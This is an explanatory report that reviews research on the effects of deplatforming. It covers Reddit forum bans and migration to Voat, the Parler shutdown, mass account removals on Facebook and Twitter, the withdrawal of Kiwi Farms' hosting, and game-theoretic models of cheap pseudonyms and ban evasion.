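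A rise like this could come entirely from milder members leaving, so the researchers also compared the same people before and after the move. Among the traced members of r/The_Donald, the share of toxic posts rose by 32%. They also used 8% more hostile words and said "we" 20% more often, which the researchers treat as a sign of stronger identification with the group. Traced members of r/Incels used 10% more hostile words, but their 10% rise in toxicity could be due to chance. The toxicity comparison includes only people who wrote at least one toxic post both before and after the move, so it leaves out anyone who started or stopped writing toxic posts when they moved.

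The community shrank because less committed members dropped out. Those who moved to r/The_Donald's new site wrote more toxically than they had on Reddit, which the researchers attribute to the loss of Reddit's moderation. After the move, members talked about their usual targets less often, but a larger share of what they said about them was toxic.

For the traced members of r/The_Donald, the fall in activity outweighed the rise in toxicity. They wrote 57% as many posts as before, and 1.32 times as large a share of them was toxic:

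0.57 × 1.32 = 0.75

A typical traced member therefore wrote about a quarter fewer toxic posts. This figure is rough because the two averages cover slightly different people and the toxicity measure covers only posts about certain targets. It also describes individuals, so the community as a whole could still return to its earlier number of toxic posts if new people joined or events drew members back, as happened with posting in June 2020.

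It is unclear how long the rise in toxicity lasted. In the r/The_Donald community as a whole, the fitted line shows a decline that would undo about three quarters of the initial rise within 120 days. The traced members showed no significant decline. Monti and colleagues found a more lasting increase on Voat, where toxicity was still elevated up to two years after both bans. Within the first six months, the average share of toxic messages rose from 21% to 30% for traced members of r/GreatAwakening and from 29% to 36% for those of r/fatpeoplehate. The researchers' software also counted vulgar language that wasn't aimed at anyone, so some of the increase may be ordinary swearing on a site that allowed it.

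Members of r/GreatAwakening who left Reddit permanently were about as active on Voat as they had been in the old forum. If their toxicity rose as much as the group's average, the number of toxic messages they wrote rose by around 40%. A ban on a committed community can therefore lead the members who move to post more harmful content, although the total may still fall if enough others stop posting.

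### When activity does not fall at all

Parler was a lightly moderated site popular with the American far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, five days after the attack on the US Capitol, and it stayed offline until 25 February. Its users could move to Gab, Rumble, Telegram and similar services, which were already running.

Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, studied people whom the research company Nielsen pays to keep tracking software on their computers or phones. The software records visits as well as posts, so the data include people who only read. The data also cover ten alternative services at once, so the study didn't rely on guessing where members went or matching their usernames.

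The researchers compared 344 people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe sites but had hardly used Parler. They estimated how the shutdown changed a Parler user's probability of visiting a site on a given day.

| Change in the probability of a daily visit | Computers | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
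| Other fringe sites | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| All fringe sites together | No significant change | No significant change |

These estimates give displacement ratios of about 1.5 on computers and 0.9 on phones. Both are approximate, because someone might visit Parler and Gab on the same day and because the estimates are imprecise. On computers, for instance, the gain on other sites could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 16 points. The study therefore can't rule out a modest fall or rise in total activity, but it shows that other sites gained a large part of the activity that Parler lost.

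This result doesn't contradict the falls in active users after the Reddit bans. Many people on Reddit came across r/The_Donald while using the site for other things, and could keep using Reddit without it. Parler's users had already chosen a fringe site, and they had others to go to during weeks of intense political conflict. The comparison group may have reacted differently to those events, although its activity had followed a similar trend in December. The study also measured visits rather than harm, so a person who went from Parler to Rumble to watch videos counts the same as one who went to Telegram to organise violence.

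### What arrivals do to the forums already there

A move can also affect people who had no connection with the banned community. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* examined six general-interest forums on Voat, including those for jokes, games and technology, over the site's whole life. It compared them with Reddit's forums on the same subjects, which together were about 158 times as active, so even a tiny fraction of Reddit's users could outnumber the people already on Voat.

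The average toxicity score in the Voat forums roughly doubled, from 0.12 in late 2015 to about 0.25 in mid-2018, then levelled off. Reddit's joke forum, the main comparison, showed no such rise. Over the whole period, Voat's joke forum was 1.8 times as toxic as Reddit's, while its technology forum was hardly more toxic than Reddit's.

The researchers tested whether newcomers had taken over by becoming the most prominent members. For each month, they counted how many other users each person had exchanged replies with, and set a threshold at the top tenth of established users. Only about 3% of newcomers passed it in a typical month. But newcomers made up 60–80% of active users in most periods, so the forums' tone could change even though few newcomers were influential. On Reddit, by contrast, newcomers tended to adapt to a forum's existing tone.

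The paper describes two periods: a "hostile takeover" until 2018 and a "toxic equilibrium" after the QAnon ban of September 2018. During the takeover, newcomers mostly replied to each other and ignored the established users. After the ban, new arrivals mixed with users who were already toxic. Most QAnon followers went to forums of their own, so the general forums received fewer and more casual newcomers.

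They measured mixing with an index based on replies:

index = (replies between the groups − replies within them) / all replies

The index fell from −0.35 in 2015 to −0.66 in August 2018, then rose to about zero by mid-2019. If 70% of users were newcomers and everyone replied at random, the index would be about −0.16, so the separation in 2018 was substantial. The later rise is less certain because of how the study defined newcomers. Anyone who had joined since the previous major ban counted as new until the next one, so in September 2018 people who had been replying to each other for almost two years all became established users at once. When newcomers were instead defined as anyone with less than six months' activity, the index still rose after the ban, but only from −0.21 to −0.08.

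The evidence that bans caused the rise in toxicity is also indirect. Toxicity rose gradually and at different times in different forums, with no clear jump at the dates of the bans. Voat advertised itself as a place with few rules, so it may have attracted toxic users regardless of what Reddit did. The paper suggests that a receiving site should limit how much new accounts can post after a large ban elsewhere, since removing prominent offenders would miss most of the newcomers. Nobody tested this on Voat before it closed in December 2020.

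### What a busy destination proves

A sudden rise in activity on another site suggests that people have moved there, but it doesn't show who they are. In the 90 days before Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, the Voat forum of the same name had 180 posts and comments. In the 90 days starting with the ban, it had 46,750, according to *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*. Some came from former members of the subreddit, but others may have come from existing Voat users or people who had heard about the ban in the news.

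To look for evidence of migration in the posts themselves, one person read 609 posts from the Voat counterparts of four closed forums and noted which mentioned moving between the sites. In r/fatpeoplehate's counterpart, such posts fell from 3.81% of the total before the ban to 0.56% after it. But the total number of posts grew so much that the estimated number about moving rose from about 7 to about 260.

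People can also talk about migrating without doing it, for example when they threaten to leave and then stay. The software used to detect this talk added further errors. Only about 20% of the posts it flagged discussed a move, and it missed 87% of the posts that did. Activity on Voat had begun to rise before Reddit closed the forum r/CringeAnarchy in April 2019, so the ban can't explain all of the increase.

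Finding the same username on both sites gives better evidence about individuals. Monti and colleagues checked this method and found that posts under the same name on Reddit and Voat resembled each other much more than posts by randomly paired users did. A matching name is therefore a fairly reliable sign that someone moved, but a person without a match may have moved under a new name. The team found 2,030 matching names for r/fatpeoplehate and 1,341 for r/GreatAwakening, about 15% and 8% of the people it estimates arrived in each case. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a public dataset for studying moderation, has the same limitation, since its records of moves to Voat include only people who kept their names.

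### How the new site affects behaviour on the old one

A ban can also have unintended effects through co-active users, who write on both sites. To study spillover, Russo and colleagues followed 69,970 people who had written more than ten posts in r/The_Donald, r/GenderCritical or r/Incels during the 18 weeks before the forum closed. For r/The_Donald, they counted the 18 weeks back from the restrictions of February 2020.

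They classed someone as co-active if the same username had at least five posts on Reddit and five on the community's new site after the ban, and none on the new site before it. They found 1,478 such people, about 2% of the members in their data. They paired each with a Reddit-only user, meaning a member who had looked equally likely to move but had no matching name on the new site. The pairing accounted for how toxic, angry and anxious their posts had been, how diverse their interests were and how central they had been to the forum. The researchers then used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups changed on Reddit.

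| | r/The_Donald | r/GenderCritical | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members in the data | 61,569 | 5,367 | 3,034 |
| Traced as co-active | 1,016 | 176 | 286 |
| Net rise in co-active users' toxicity | 23% | 41% | 20% |
| Extra toxicity in weeks 1–4, in points | 2.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Extra toxicity in weeks 13–16, in points | 6.6 | 10.3 | 7.3 |

The percentages are calculated after subtracting the change among Reddit-only users. For r/The_Donald, co-active users' toxicity rose by 68% in total, but much of this increase also occurred among Reddit-only users. Points are measured on a toxicity scale from 0 to 100.

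Members of r/The_Donald who did more of their posting on the new site became more toxic on Reddit, and the gap between them and Reddit-only users widened by about 2% a week. This suggests that people pick up habits on the new site and bring them back to Reddit.

The timing fits this explanation only in part. Of the co-active users, 10% made their first post on the new site in the first seven weeks after the ban, 84% between weeks 8 and 12, and 6% later. The gap for r/The_Donald did grow most after week 12. But co-active users from r/GenderCritical and r/Incels were already about 8 points more toxic in the first four weeks, when hardly any of them had posted on the new site. They may already have been reading it. Or the ban may have angered them more than it angered their counterparts, and the anger could have led them both to write more toxically and to join the new site later. Pairing people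 by their behaviour before the ban can't account for differences in how they reacted to it.

The delay of two to three months also doesn't apply to everyone who moves. Monti and colleagues saw new accounts on Voat peak around the dates of the bans, and members of r/The_Donald moved in large numbers as soon as they could no longer post on Reddit. Russo and colleagues excluded anyone who had tried the new site before the ban or gave up Reddit afterwards. Those people were probably the most eager to move, so the finding concerns members who still had a use for Reddit. A platform that checked for spillover after a month would have missed most of the moves by these remaining members.

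Changed usernames are another source of error, because some people in the Reddit-only group probably wrote on the new site under other names. If they became more toxic too, the true difference between the groups is larger than the estimate. The figure of 286 for r/Incels is also questionable. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had found exactly 286 matching names in total for that community, and the requirement of at least five posts on each site should have excluded some of them.

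### Closing one forum or all its relatives

What members do on Reddit after a ban depends partly on whether similar forums are still open. Reddit closed r/GenderCritical in June 2020, on the same day as about 2,000 other forums, including the closely related r/Gender_Critical and r/TrueLesbians. When it closed r/Incels in 2017, it left the similar r/Braincels open for almost two more years.

Russo and colleagues measured what share of each person's Reddit posts went to the 50 forums most similar to the closed one. Among co-active users from r/Incels, this share rose from 15% to 50%, growing about 6% a week faster than among Reddit-only users. For r/GenderCritical, the two groups did not differ significantly. Russo and colleagues suggest that its members could not regroup because Reddit had closed the places where they would have done so.

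Toxicity followed a different pattern. Co-active users from r/GenderCritical had the largest net rise of the three communities, even though their related forums were gone. Co-active users from r/Incels were more toxic than their counterparts from the start, but the gap did not widen. The authors think r/Braincels let members of both groups carry on as before, so joining the new site made less difference. Closing related forums may therefore stop a community from reassembling on the platform without reducing toxicity among its angriest members.

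A related forum also stayed open after the r/GreatAwakening ban. Monti and colleagues report that 70% of the traced members who remained on Reddit posted in r/The_Donald after the ban, and 38% posted in r/conspiracy. Some had probably used these forums before. After the r/fatpeoplehate ban, when Reddit quickly closed the copies that members set up, only 6% posted in r/fatlogic, the nearest remaining forum on the subject. These communities differ in much more than the number of related forums, so the comparison supports the authors' explanation but doesn't prove it.

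### Why the results differ from those of 2015

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why one found that hate words fell by at least 80% after the 2015 bans and the other found that co-active users became more toxic. The study of the 2015 bans counted hate words, including those in the closed forums, so its figures partly reflect the loss of those forums. Russo and colleagues used the median toxicity score of everything a person wrote on Reddit in a week, which also reflects ordinary insults. Members may be friendly to each other in their own forum and ruder elsewhere, where they meet opponents. Losing the forum could then raise their toxicity score even as they used less of its slang.

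The studies also measured different people. The 2015 averages covered anyone with at least five posts in the closed forum. The spillover study included only people with more than ten posts and concentrated on the minority who had joined a new site. If a tenth of a forum's members became 23% more toxic and the rest became 7% less toxic, the average would still fall by 4%, about as much as Cima and colleagues found after the 2020 bans.

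r/GenderCritical shows both effects after a single ban. Its regular members who stayed on Reddit had the largest average fall in toxicity in the study by Cima and colleagues, from 0.167 to 0.141. The 176 co-active users in the spillover study nevertheless became considerably more toxic than the members with whom the researchers had paired them.

For r/The_Donald, the researchers' choice of cutoff date also matters. Russo and colleagues compared the weeks before and after February 2020 and found that even Reddit-only users became more toxic. Cima and colleagues compared the periods before and after the formal closure in June and found an average toxicity of 0.145 in both. Their "before" period included four months when most members could not post in the forum, so any rise in toxicity that began in February would have raised the baseline and hidden the change.

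The communities also had different reasons to stay angry. r/The_Donald was a political movement in an election year, while most members of r/fatpeoplehate kept using Reddit for other things. No study has separately measured how r/fatpeoplehate's co-active users behaved on Reddit. If Monti and colleagues are right that these users made up about 15% of the subreddit's members, the 2015 averages could hide a rise among them.

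## Does it work better to remove leaders, many accounts or the hosting?

Instead of closing a forum, a platform can remove a community's leaders or thousands of its accounts. The companies that keep a website online can also stop serving it. In most of the cases researchers have studied, harmful activity or attention fell by between about a tenth and almost two thirds in the places they measured. Nobody has tried these measures on comparable communities, so the figures don't show which works best. The cases do suggest why only some communities recover.

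### Removing an organisation's leaders

*Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) studied six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. It followed the organisations' audiences, not the removed members. An audience included anyone who had interacted with the removed members in the previous month or seen more than four of their posts. A 10% sample contained 26,359 people, so the audiences together numbered about 260,000.

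Facebook removed each organisation's leaders once its investigators had enough evidence, so the removals happened on different dates. The researchers could therefore compare the audiences of organisations that had just lost their leaders with the audiences of organisations that still had them. This comparison covered 44 days. To extend it to 73 days, they added groups of Facebook users who had similar interests and activity but did not view the organisations' content.

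Before the removals, audience members saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day, according to Facebook's hate-speech classifier. Afterwards they saw almost half a post fewer a day, a fall of about 10%. The number still fell when the researchers excluded everything the removed members had written, so the audience had not switched to other sources of hate. Audience members also wrote slightly fewer hateful posts, but they wrote less overall, and the hateful share did not change.

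The most committed followers, the quarter of the audience who had seen the most of the leaders' content, at first viewed and wrote more hateful posts. Over the longer period, the estimated effect on this group was also a decrease. The longer data include one more removal, which could have changed the average, but the estimates for nearly every organisation moved in the same direction. The initial backlash is less certain, because one of the simpler statistical models did not show it.

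Thomas and Wahedi infer from the drop in interaction among audience members that the leaders did not rebuild their networks on Facebook. This evidence is indirect, and a leader who returned to a much smaller circle could easily go unnoticed. They also argue that the backlash shows the closest followers had no other platform to go to, because otherwise they would have become less active on Facebook straight away. This argument is weak because Russo and colleagues found that members of banned Reddit forums who joined a new site became more toxic on Reddit, so people can post more hate on the old platform even when they have a new one. Thomas and Wahedi both work at Meta, which owns Facebook and does not release the individual data, so outsiders can't check the results.

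### Removing tens of thousands of accounts

After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter banned Donald Trump and removed about 70,000 accounts, most of them for promoting QAnon. These accounts belonged to a smaller number of people, because many people had several accounts, according to a Twitter statement quoted by Social Media Today (2021).

According to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, McCabe and colleagues (2024, *Nature*) followed 599,686 American Twitter users who had shared links during the 2020 election cycle. Twitter removed 1,361 of these users between 8 and 12 January 2021. They made up about one in 440 of the panel but had shared 24% of its misinformation, which the study measured by counting links to unreliable sources.

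David Lazer, who led the research, puts the fall in such links after the removals at about 50% in Northeastern University's *Banning Twitter users reduced misinformation and improved discourse after Jan. 6*. If the removed accounts had been responsible for 24% of the links and nobody else had changed, the total would have fallen by only 24%. Everyone else must therefore have shared about a third less:

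(50 − 24) / (100 − 24) = 0.34

This is a rough calculation, because the 24% covers a longer period than the weeks around the removals. Part of the additional fall occurred because users can't retweet an account that no longer exists. About a quarter of the remaining panel had followed at least one of the removed accounts, and these followers retweeted less misinformation afterwards. Miller and Hendrix (2024) report in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* that other users who had regularly spread false claims, including QAnon followers, chose to leave Twitter.

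It is unclear how much of the 50% fall in misinformation on Twitter the removals caused. Much of the misinformation concerned the election result, and the dispute over it was coming to an end. Misinformation declined right after the 2016 election without any mass removal, but after the 2020 election it stayed high until 6 January. The attack itself may also have made people more reluctant to share such claims. The researchers say they could not reliably separate the size of the removals' effect from the effects of these events.

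Twitter users' political behaviour changed in two stages, much as the committed followers' did on Facebook. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) studied 2.9 million tweets from 1,778 people surveyed before the removals. The researchers rated the political slant of the news sites each person linked to and compared the results with those for similar accounts on Reddit, whose users had seen the same news. Immediately after the removals, the Twitter users shared more partisan sources, a shift comparable to replacing the *Washington Post* with *HuffPost*. Over the following year they moved back towards the centre. Neither change occurred on Reddit. But conservative users were less likely to stay active on Twitter, so some of the later moderation may reflect who had left.

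Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in a longer study of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*. They grouped accounts into 25 communities according to who retweeted whom, then used data from before Twitter's interventions to forecast each community's share of vaccine tweets.

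Right after the removals, the odds that a vaccine tweet came from the community that included Trump's account were 86% below the forecast, and from March 2021 until late 2022 they were still 64% below. But in that later period, the odds were 3.6 times the forecast for a neighbouring community of right-wing influencers and 2.7 times for one of right-wing commentators. Both communities also got more retweets per follower and began linking to less reliable news sources.

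These results don't show that activity moved from the removed accounts to their neighbours, because a community's share of tweets can also rise when others lose interest. For example, communities sceptical of vaccines went from about 25% of the tweets to about 60%. Their share would have risen to 57% if they had kept tweeting at the same rate while everyone else cut their tweets by three quarters. The forecasts also came from 2020, before most people could get a vaccine and before the arguments over making it compulsory. The researchers say their findings are consistent with an ineffective policy but don't prove that the policy caused the increases.

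A platform's owner can also reverse mass removals. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company restored many accounts, including Trump's that November. By the end of the year, the odds that a vaccine tweet came from Trump's community had risen by 85%.

### Removing prominent individuals

Studies of a single platform can't show whether an audience has followed someone elsewhere. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their 2024 study by measuring how often people searched for 101 banned influencers on Google and read about them on Wikipedia. The study covers 165 bans by Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube between 2016 and 2021. Its comparison group was influencers whom a platform banned later.

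Attention jumped in the month of the ban and then declined for the rest of the year. After twelve months, the estimated fall was 63% for Google (plausible range 46–75%) and 43% for Wikipedia (24–57%), so both figures are fairly uncertain.

The researchers consider these minimum estimates. A ban usually follows a scandal, and they reason that a scandal can only increase attention to someone, so attention would have fallen further without it. This reasoning holds for the first weeks but not necessarily for a whole year. Someone can also lose their employer, publisher or allies over a scandal, and attention to them might then fall even without a ban.

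Bans reduced attention most for people who were already famous. A year before their bans, the most popular third of the influencers averaged about 13,000 Wikipedia views a day, compared with 100 for the others. After the bans, Google interest relative to its earlier level was 59% lower for the popular group than for the others. Attention also fell further for people banned for misinformation than for those banned for other reasons.

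The study found no significant difference between temporary and permanent bans, and the researchers recommend that platforms consider temporary ones. But the comparison is too imprecise to show that the two kinds of ban work equally well. In the Google data, the attention remaining after a temporary ban could plausibly be anywhere from 45% lower to 135% higher than after a permanent one.

Searches also measure casual interest better than devotion, because a fan who has joined an influencer's Telegram channel doesn't need Google to find it. The researchers suggest that bans mainly reduce attention from people who come across an influencer by chance, while committed followers seek the influencer out. This would explain why Parler's users, who had deliberately chosen a fringe site, went to other fringe sites when it closed.

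### Withdrawing a site's hosting

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members harass people online and offline, often targeting transgender or autistic people. In August 2022 one of them sent armed police to the home of a Canadian transgender activist by falsely reporting a crime. The activist started a campaign on Twitter to get technology companies to stop serving the forum. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) analysed what followed, using the forum's 10.1 million posts, its Telegram channels and estimates of its web traffic.

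The forum depended on outside companies to carry its traffic and protect it from attacks that flood a website with requests. These companies withdrew one after another.

| 2022 | Event | Effect on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August | Attackers flood the site | Posts fall by 35% but recover the next day |
| 26–28 August | Internet providers block routes to the site | Two days of silence; members start moving to Telegram on 27 August |
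| 3 September | Cloudflare stops protecting the site | Posts fall by about 20% |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, also stops | Activity falls much further |
| 15 September | A third protection company and a domain provider withdraw | Every version of the site is offline by 18 September |
| 27 September | The operator restores the forum | Members return |
| 23 October | Zayo, a large network company, blocks the site | A week of silence |
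| 30 October | The operator restores it again | Activity settles at about half its earlier level |

Cloudflare's decision also brought the forum publicity. Searches for it rose sevenfold, and visits increased sharply for a few days.

The move to Telegram was quick but temporary. Messages there increased most when the whole forum was offline, then gradually declined after it came back. At times in early October and November, the forum and its Telegram channels together carried more messages than the forum alone had before the disruption. By that count, the displacement ratio was briefly above 1. But chat messages tend to be shorter than forum posts, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much activity had moved.

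Activity on Lolcow Farm, the main rival of Kiwi Farms, did not change significantly. Its users mostly post anonymously, so some Kiwi Farms members may have joined without being traceable, but any who did were too few to raise the total noticeably. A similar forum was not enough to attract the community while the operator of Kiwi Farms was promising to return. He posted 107 announcements on Telegram during the period, mostly about when and where members could reach the site.

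Four months after the campaign began, active users, posts and visits had all fallen by about half. Vu and colleagues had no comparison group for this estimate, but the forum had been growing steadily for years, so the disruption is the most likely cause.

They report that 87% of casual users left, while about half of the core members, the 9% of users who had written 80% of the posts, stayed. Both figures exaggerate how many people the disruption drove away, because they include everyone who had posted since 2013, even people who had stopped years earlier, and count anyone who did not post after 3 September 2022 as having left. Core members who stayed wrote about three posts a day, down from three and a half.

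The disruption also attracted newcomers. After 3 September, 1,571 new usernames appeared, and only 83 of them looked like old members returning under a similar name. In their first two weeks, newcomers' posts became 2 to 2.5 times as toxic, but their toxicity later settled at the older members' level.

It is unclear whether the halving lasted. The forum recovered from further attacks and at some point returned to "the same activity level as before the interruption". That interruption could be the 2022 disruption or a later one. Between May and July 2023 the forum operated mainly on the dark web, which people can reach only with special software. It is also unclear whether harassment fell, because the researchers had no police reports or complaints from victims.

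### What lets a community recover

The cases differ in what the organisers could still do and where their followers could go.

| Removal | Organisers afterwards | Places to go | Last reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's hate organisations | Lost their accounts all at once | Other platforms, not measured | About 10% fewer hateful posts seen, over 44 days |
| Twitter accounts, 2021 | Lost their accounts, but Twitter restored some in 2022 | Fringe sites and related communities on Twitter | About 50% fewer misinformation links, within weeks |
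| 101 influencers | Free to use other platforms | Their channels elsewhere | 63% less interest on Google, after a year |
| Kiwi Farms | Operator kept control of the forum's content | Telegram, then the restored forum | About half the activity, after four months |
| Parler | Company restored the site after six weeks | Several fringe sites already running | No significant change in total use of fringe sites |

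The best explanation for Kiwi Farms' recovery is that its operator was still free to act. Reddit can delete a forum and everything in it, but the owner of an independent site can keep a copy and put it back online. The operator of Kiwi Farms found new suppliers, built his own protection against attacks and eventually hosted the forum through his own company. Before 2022, the forum's only long interruption was in 2017, when he closed it himself for 19 days because people were harassing his family.

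Vu and colleagues conclude that removing a site's services is unlikely to work well unless someone also stops its maintainer, for instance by arrest or deterrence. Even that may not be enough if others can take over. After the FBI closed the drug market Silk Road and arrested its founder, the trade split among several smaller markets. When police seized RaidForums, a forum for stolen data, successors soon appeared. Facebook tries to prevent this by removing several hundred core members together, so that nobody is left to help returning members find each other.

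A community built around a shared belief may depend less on its leaders. On Voat, QAnon followers rebuilt more of their old connections than members of r/fatpeoplehate did. Monti and colleagues suggest that QAnon's many sub-topics helped, because small groups had formed around them and could continue on a new site. Many QAnon followers joined other conspiracy forums on Voat, while former members of r/fatpeoplehate also joined forums about games and technology. But QAnon followers had more places to go, both on Voat and on Reddit, so the study can't separate the effect of the belief from that of the available destinations.

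Given QAnon's resilience, misinformation could have fallen on Twitter while the movement carried on elsewhere, a possibility that Manoel Horta Ribeiro raises in Miller and Hendrix's article. Many of the accounts that Twitter removed in January 2021 belonged to QAnon followers, and some other followers chose to leave.

Timing also mattered, because the companies serving Kiwi Farms withdrew over about seven weeks, and until mid-September the operator usually had another supplier or web address to fall back on. The forum went silent for a week only when every address had failed, and it went silent again when large network companies blocked it. By then the campaign had shrunk, from almost 900 tweets on its busiest day in August to fewer than 100 a day within a few weeks, and the forum's return did not revive it.

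The companies were also reluctant to continue. Cloudflare had argued that it should act on court orders, not public pressure, and changed its position only when it saw an immediate threat to life. In May 2023 Harica, a Greek company that certifies dark-web sites, announced that it would withdraw Kiwi Farms' certificates, then postponed this a day later. Vu and colleagues doubt that courts would do better. They estimate that each round would take months instead of hours if a regulator had to assess each step and then ask a judge for the next order. The forum's operator needed little more than a week to restore it after each of its two longest outages in autumn 2022.

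## What does a ban achieve when new accounts are nearly free?

The operator of Kiwi Farms had to find new suppliers before he could bring his forum back, but someone who has lost only an account can often open another within minutes. If nobody connects the two accounts, the owner returns as a newcomer with a clean record and loses only what they had built up under the old name.

### Why punishment fails when names are free

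Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this problem as a game that strangers play over many rounds. In each round the players meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. A player earns the following points:

| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player cheats | 2 | 0 |

Cheating earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But if both cheat they earn nothing, and if both cooperate they earn a point each. After every round some players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up how each name has behaved, but a player who takes a new name looks like a newcomer.

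If names are permanent, people can keep each other honest by cooperating with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. A cheater gains one point now but loses two in the next round, when the next partner retaliates. Cheating therefore lowers the expected score of anyone who is more likely than not to still be playing in that round.

If names are free, the same rule fails, because a player can cheat, take a new name and meet a partner who sees a newcomer and cooperates. The two-point penalty falls on a name nobody uses any more. A ban has the same weakness because it applies to an account, not to the person behind it.

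The players could threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. In theory, this threat keeps everyone honest even when names are free, but a single malicious player or accidental slip would end cooperation permanently. Friedman and Resnick therefore looked for rules that would let cooperation survive occasional mistakes in a large group.

The proposed rule rewards a good record instead of punishing a bad one. Newcomers must cooperate with established players, who may cheat them in some rounds, a practice called "paying dues". Anyone who cheats and returns under a new name has to go through this again. Established players cheat newcomers just often enough to cancel the gain from cheating and starting over. If players stay for ten rounds on average, newcomers must be cheated in about 58% of rounds.

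Apart from the effect of mistakes, the average number of points per player per round is then

average = 1 − a / (2 − a)

where a is the share of players who leave after each round. With an average stay of ten rounds, a is 0.1 and the group loses about 5% of what full cooperation would earn. With an average stay of four rounds, it loses 14%. Communities with many newcomers therefore pay the most for free names.

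Friedman and Resnick also prove that no other stable rule does noticeably better when the group is large and mistakes are rare. To keep anyone from wanting to cheat and start again, established players must expect to earn sufficiently more than newcomers. The least wasteful way to do this is to transfer points from newcomers to established players. Restricting newcomers to low-stakes dealings also deters cheating, but the points they lose go to nobody.

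### What honest newcomers pay

Every newcomer gets worse treatment at first, including people who have never cheated. On eBay, for example, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once. Friedman and Resnick also retell a newspaper report about an online support group for some 400 parents of premature babies. After members discovered that one participant had deceived them for months, many stopped posting, and the group began checking that people really had premature babies. The suspicion put some newcomers off.

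An entry fee could replace the dues, since anyone who kept returning would have to keep paying. But a fee high enough to deter the rich may exclude the poor. In one of the paper's examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, so taking part is worth at most about ten points, and losing the same amount of money hurts a poor player a hundred times as much as a rich one. A fee equivalent to one point for a rich player, roughly the gain from cheating once, is equivalent to 100 points for a poor player, which is more than taking part is worth.

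"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" recommends a system in which a trusted intermediary gives each person a single pseudonym for each community. Encryption would prevent even the intermediary from knowing which pseudonym belonged to whom. Members could then trust newcomers without learning their real names, because a person who lost a pseudonym could not get another. Ford and Strauss, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, blame the lack of accountability online on disposable identities rather than anonymity. They propose handing out pseudonyms at in-person gatherings, so that nobody can collect two.

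Free accounts also let one party pose as many people at once. Douceur (2002) showed in *The Sybil Attack* that this can defeat networks that guard against faulty computers by relying on several, because one owner may control them all. He concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reviewed 90 papers that mention the problem and found no general solution. Banning one account on a forum may therefore leave its owner with many others.

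### How much faster bans reduce presence

A simple model, with invented figures, shows when it helps to ban accounts sooner. Suppose an account survives for L days before the platform bans it, and its owner takes R days to replace it. R is the replacement time. If the owner uses one account at a time and always comes back, they are present for this share of the time:

presence = L / (L + R)

| Account survives (L) | Replacement takes (R) | Presence | Accounts used per year |
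|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30 days | 67% | 4 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 50% | 6 |
| 2 days | 0.01 days (14 minutes) | 99.5% | 182 |
| 1 day | 0.01 days (14 minutes) | 99% | 361 |

Halving how long an account survives cuts its owner's time on the platform by a quarter if replacing the account takes a month, but hardly changes it if replacement takes 14 minutes, as it might for the operator of an AI agent. To keep that operator away half the time, the platform would have to ban every account within 14 minutes.

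Owning several accounts has a similar effect. Someone with three accounts, each lasting 60 days before a ban and taking 30 days to replace, would have at least one active 96% of the time if the bans were independent.

Bans may still reduce harm even when an owner immediately replaces each banned account. With each ban, the owner loses the account's followers, history and standing with other members. An owner who starts again every day has little chance to build an audience or gain trust, so frequent bans can limit harms that depend on either. They do much less to stop someone who only needs to send a victim one threatening message.

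### When returning stops paying

A new account is worth opening only if it brings in more than it costs:

value per day × L > cost of a new account

An account may bring its owner money, attention or the satisfaction of annoying people, but the owner also spends money and time on it and may risk punishment. An account that earns 40 cents a day breaks even after two and a half days if it costs a dollar to set up, and after 36 minutes if it costs one cent. A platform can therefore make returning after a ban unprofitable by finding new accounts sooner, making them more expensive, or both.

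The formula assumes that an account is useful from its first minute. Often it isn't, because the platform restricts new accounts or because nobody trusts them yet. If an account is useless for its first W days, the condition becomes

value per day × (L − W) > cost of a new account

This waiting period works like Friedman and Resnick's dues, and it makes faster bans effective again. Suppose an owner takes 14 minutes to replace a banned account, and new accounts are useless for one day. If each account survives for two days, the owner can do harm about half the time. If the platform cuts survival to one day, the owner is still present 99% of the time but never has a usable account, even if accounts are free. Honest newcomers wait only once, whereas the banned owner waits after every ban. Someone who already holds several accounts would lose less.

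### Returning accounts on Wikipedia

In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022), Niverthi, Verma and Kumar measured survival and replacement time on Wikipedia. Wikipedia's moderators keep records of accounts they have found to belong to the same owner. The researchers used these to match banned accounts with the ones their owners opened next, and analysed the first such pair for each of 8,551 owners.

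| | Banned account | Next account |
|---|---|---|
| Median time active | 18 days | 3.5 days |
| Median number of edits | 15 | 6 |

The median owner came back after 4 days and 20 hours. At that rate, an owner whose accounts lasted 18 days would be present 79% of the time, and one whose accounts lasted 3.5 days, 42%. Shorter survival made a large difference because owners took days to return. If they had returned in 14 minutes, they would have been present more than 99% of the time in either case. These percentages are rough because they are based on medians, and some owners waited many months.

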